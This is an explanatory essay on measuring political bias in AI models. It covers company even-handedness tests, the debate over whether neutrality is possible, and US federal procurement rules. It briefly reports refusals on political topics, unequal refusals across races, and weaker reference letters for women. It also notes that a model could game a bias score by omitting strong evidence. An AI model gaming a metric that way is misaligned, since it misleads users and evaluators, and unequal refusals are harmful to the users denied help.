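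| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing perspectives most often, in 46% of replies, and Llama 4 had the highest refusal rate, at 9%. Anthropic weighted all pairs equally, so a minor dispute counted as much as one that dominates elections. The test also focused on US politics and on single replies.

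When GPT-5 regraded a sample, it agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because most pairs pass. Two graders that each passed a random 90% of pairs would agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. In a similar evaluation, human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time.

GPT-5 had lower bias scores than OpenAI's earlier models on OpenAI's test but came fifth of six on Anthropic's. Part of the difference may be because Anthropic tested its own models with their system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and GPT-5 without one. Gemini also had none and scored highest, so the missing prompt can't be the whole explanation.

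The two companies also emphasize different kinds of equality. OpenAI wants a reply's coverage to stay the same when the user's slant changes, unless the user asks for only one side. Anthropic wants each side to get equally good help with what it asked for. If a model sent everyone the reply with 80% of its arguments against rent control, its coverage would not change with the user's slant, but opponents of rent control would get four times as many arguments for their view as supporters would for theirs.

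In October 2026, Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error, so it is hard to compare the score with the previous year's 94% and 95%. The site ran its own test of 36 pairs on Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, using a judge from another company, and the two models passed between 34 and 36. So few pairs can't confirm a rate of 99%, because a model with a true rate of 92% would still pass all 36 about 5% of the time.

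### Matched answers with unequal evidence

Two replies can have the same length, tone and number of citations even though the evidence for one side is much weaker. Suppose 90 of 100 equally good studies find that a policy reduces crime and 10 find that it does not. A model writes an essay for each side and cites five real studies in each. A grader who compares the essays will find them even-handed, but the cited studies split 50 to 50 instead of 90 to 10, a distance of 0.40 from the research.

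Under Anthropic's criterion of similar "strength of evidence", a strict grader would mark down a model that accurately reported stronger evidence for one side than for the other. The model could raise its score by leaving out good studies for the stronger side or adding poor ones for the weaker side.

Whether it is fair to argue both sides equally strongly depends on the task. People who request a persuasive essay know they will get one side of the argument, and a model can reasonably make the best case for each side. Anthropic's test also includes requests to evaluate the evidence for a position or to say what research supports it. An accurate model should often answer these requests differently for the two sides.

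Anthropic wants to avoid false balance. Its list of ideal behaviours includes being factually accurate and giving multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. But none of the three measures checks claims against outside sources. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* also reports that GPT-5, used as a grader, sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one seemed helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

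Evaluators could add a neutral prompt to each pair, such as "What does the research show about this policy and crime?", and compare the reply with a published review. They could also check every citation. Both steps require people to agree on which review to trust, so they work better for crime rates than for abortion.

### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They give five main reasons why no model can fully achieve it:

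1. Every reply on a political topic takes some position, and even neutrality affirms values such as tolerance and civility.
2. The political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are political views too.
3. Taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger.
4. Nobody can confirm that neutrality has succeeded, since the consequences of an action are uncertain and people's intentions are hidden.
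5. Developers rely on biased data and human judgements, and a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a particular reply.

Neutrality rests on values, but a value such as tolerance need not favour either side in a dispute about rent control. A reply can also describe the arguments for and against rent control without recommending a moderate rent limit, which is itself a political position.

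The point about inaction is more convincing, as the refusals to criticize restrictive leaders suggest. It shows that a refusal isn't neutral in its effects, but not that every informative reply also favours the stronger side.

Neutrality that is hard to confirm is not necessarily impossible. An evaluator can measure a model's output distribution without knowing the developer's intentions or predicting an election. The technical argument about single replies no longer applies under the repaired definition, which treats variation around a neutral average as random error. Biased training data make neutrality difficult, but a developer may still be able to bring a model within a stated tolerance.

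The best reply is therefore to give up neutrality between all values but keep neutrality on particular disputes. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge a version of this reply, allowing that "neutrality of justification" may be possible if people accept that it depends on values such as tolerance. A principle is neutral in this sense if its defence doesn't assume that one view of the good life is better than another. For example, a developer could tell a model to describe each side of a dispute about rent in terms its supporters would accept, and could defend that instruction to tenants and landlords without deciding who is right.

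Somebody still has to choose the disputes on which a model should be neutral, and the impossibility argument still largely applies to that choice. Fisher and colleagues turned articles of the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 48 opinion questions and decided that models should answer them directly instead of presenting several viewpoints. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave direct answers 64.6% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of its replies. Someone who thought these rights were open to debate would prefer Claude's behaviour. Fisher and colleagues call their choice of desired answers subjective.

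Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they argue that neutrality can still be a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate it:

| Approximation | What happens |
|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer |
| Avoidance | It gives a related reply without answering the question |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable viewpoints |
| Output transparency | It labels the bias in its reply |
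| Uniform neutrality | It treats users and similar topics alike |
| Reflective neutrality | It matches each user's own political leaning |
| System transparency | The developer discloses the model's overall bias |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users can choose among models with different biases |

Different forms of political neutrality can conflict. Fisher and colleagues write uniform neutrality as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), where M(x|K) is the model's reply to prompt x from a user with characteristics K. If K describes a liberal and L a conservative, the two replies should be nearly the same. Reflective neutrality requires them to differ, so moving a model towards one form moves it away from the other.

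On 150 political opinion questions, each asked in 20 formats, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3% of its replies. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without labelling its bias in 20.8% of replies, and Llama 3.3 did so in 8.1%. GPT-4o also classified the replies, and two people checked a sample, with a 75% agreement rate. The large difference between GPT-4o and R1 is probably real, but the exact figures are less certain.

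Fisher and colleagues also warn that including every viewpoint can make weak claims look credible. They note that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so a more neutral reply could be less accurate.

### US federal rules

The US government has tried to require both accuracy and neutrality in the models it buys. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, in July 2025. Its "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and science, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must not manipulate replies in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

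The truth-seeking principle uses the evidence as its reference. The neutrality principle partly concerns developers' intent, since it forbids them to intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user requests those judgements or can readily find out about them. A company could therefore comply with this part by disclosing a slant, and an accidental slant would not clearly violate it. An evaluator can't tell from the outputs alone whether a slant was intentional, just as they can't distinguish the causes in AMBEDKAR's definition.

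The order makes compliance a condition of federal contracts. If an agency ends a contract because a vendor broke these terms and did not correct the problem in time, the vendor must pay for removing the model.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must request each model's acceptable use policy, technical documentation, user guides and a way for users to report biased replies. They may also request system prompts and the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. The guidance sets no passing score for these tests. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance expires two years after its issue unless the office extends it. The Department of Energy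 (2026) made the guidance part of its mandatory policy in May.

Hickok (2026) criticized the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Both company tests have the first problem, since each company chose its own standard, prompts and grader. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) calls for monitoring that would let policymakers and the public understand and influence how AI affects politics.

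The wording of the neutrality rule changed several times in 2026. In March, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, released a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma, which the December guidance had not done. Crowell & Moring explained in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) that GSA removed the example in June but kept the neutrality principles. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still objected to parts of the revised draft, including its "unbiased AI principles", according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

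The final clause took effect on October 19, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, along with the ban on building in partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The clause caps the contractor's liability for removing a model at 25% of the value of the affected order.

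The final clause keeps the evidence reference but drops most of the language about neutrality. The government may still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend their use at any time. A contractor must also report, within seven days, changes that materially increase bias. Without a stated reference or tolerance, a contractor cannot know in advance which results would count as bias.

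### Complaints from both sides

Conservatives have good evidence for some of their complaints. The executive order describes an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers in images. That is an error under an evidence reference, even if equal shares are appropriate in fiction. The order also describes a model that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for other races, which violates equal treatment. Its third example, a model's answer that a user should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, is weaker evidence of a pattern because it concerns one strange moral question. But Fisher and colleagues cite research that found a liberal bias in most current models, and Hall's users perceived the same slant.

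The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's brief *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which shares the order's title, called the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning". The order lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts it associates with DEI, and it names no conservative idea as an example of dogma. A vendor might therefore make a model avoid research on racial discrimination even where the evidence is good, which would conflict with the order's requirement that models be truthful.

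The order also counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation" in outputs as DEI, so an official might object if the developer of the hypothetical engineer model adjusted it to produce equal shares. The order's supporters and critics might agree more easily on tests that use counterfactual pairs. A model that refuses to celebrate one race but celebrates others fails such a test, and so did the chatbots that wrote weaker reference letters for women than for men with the same biography.
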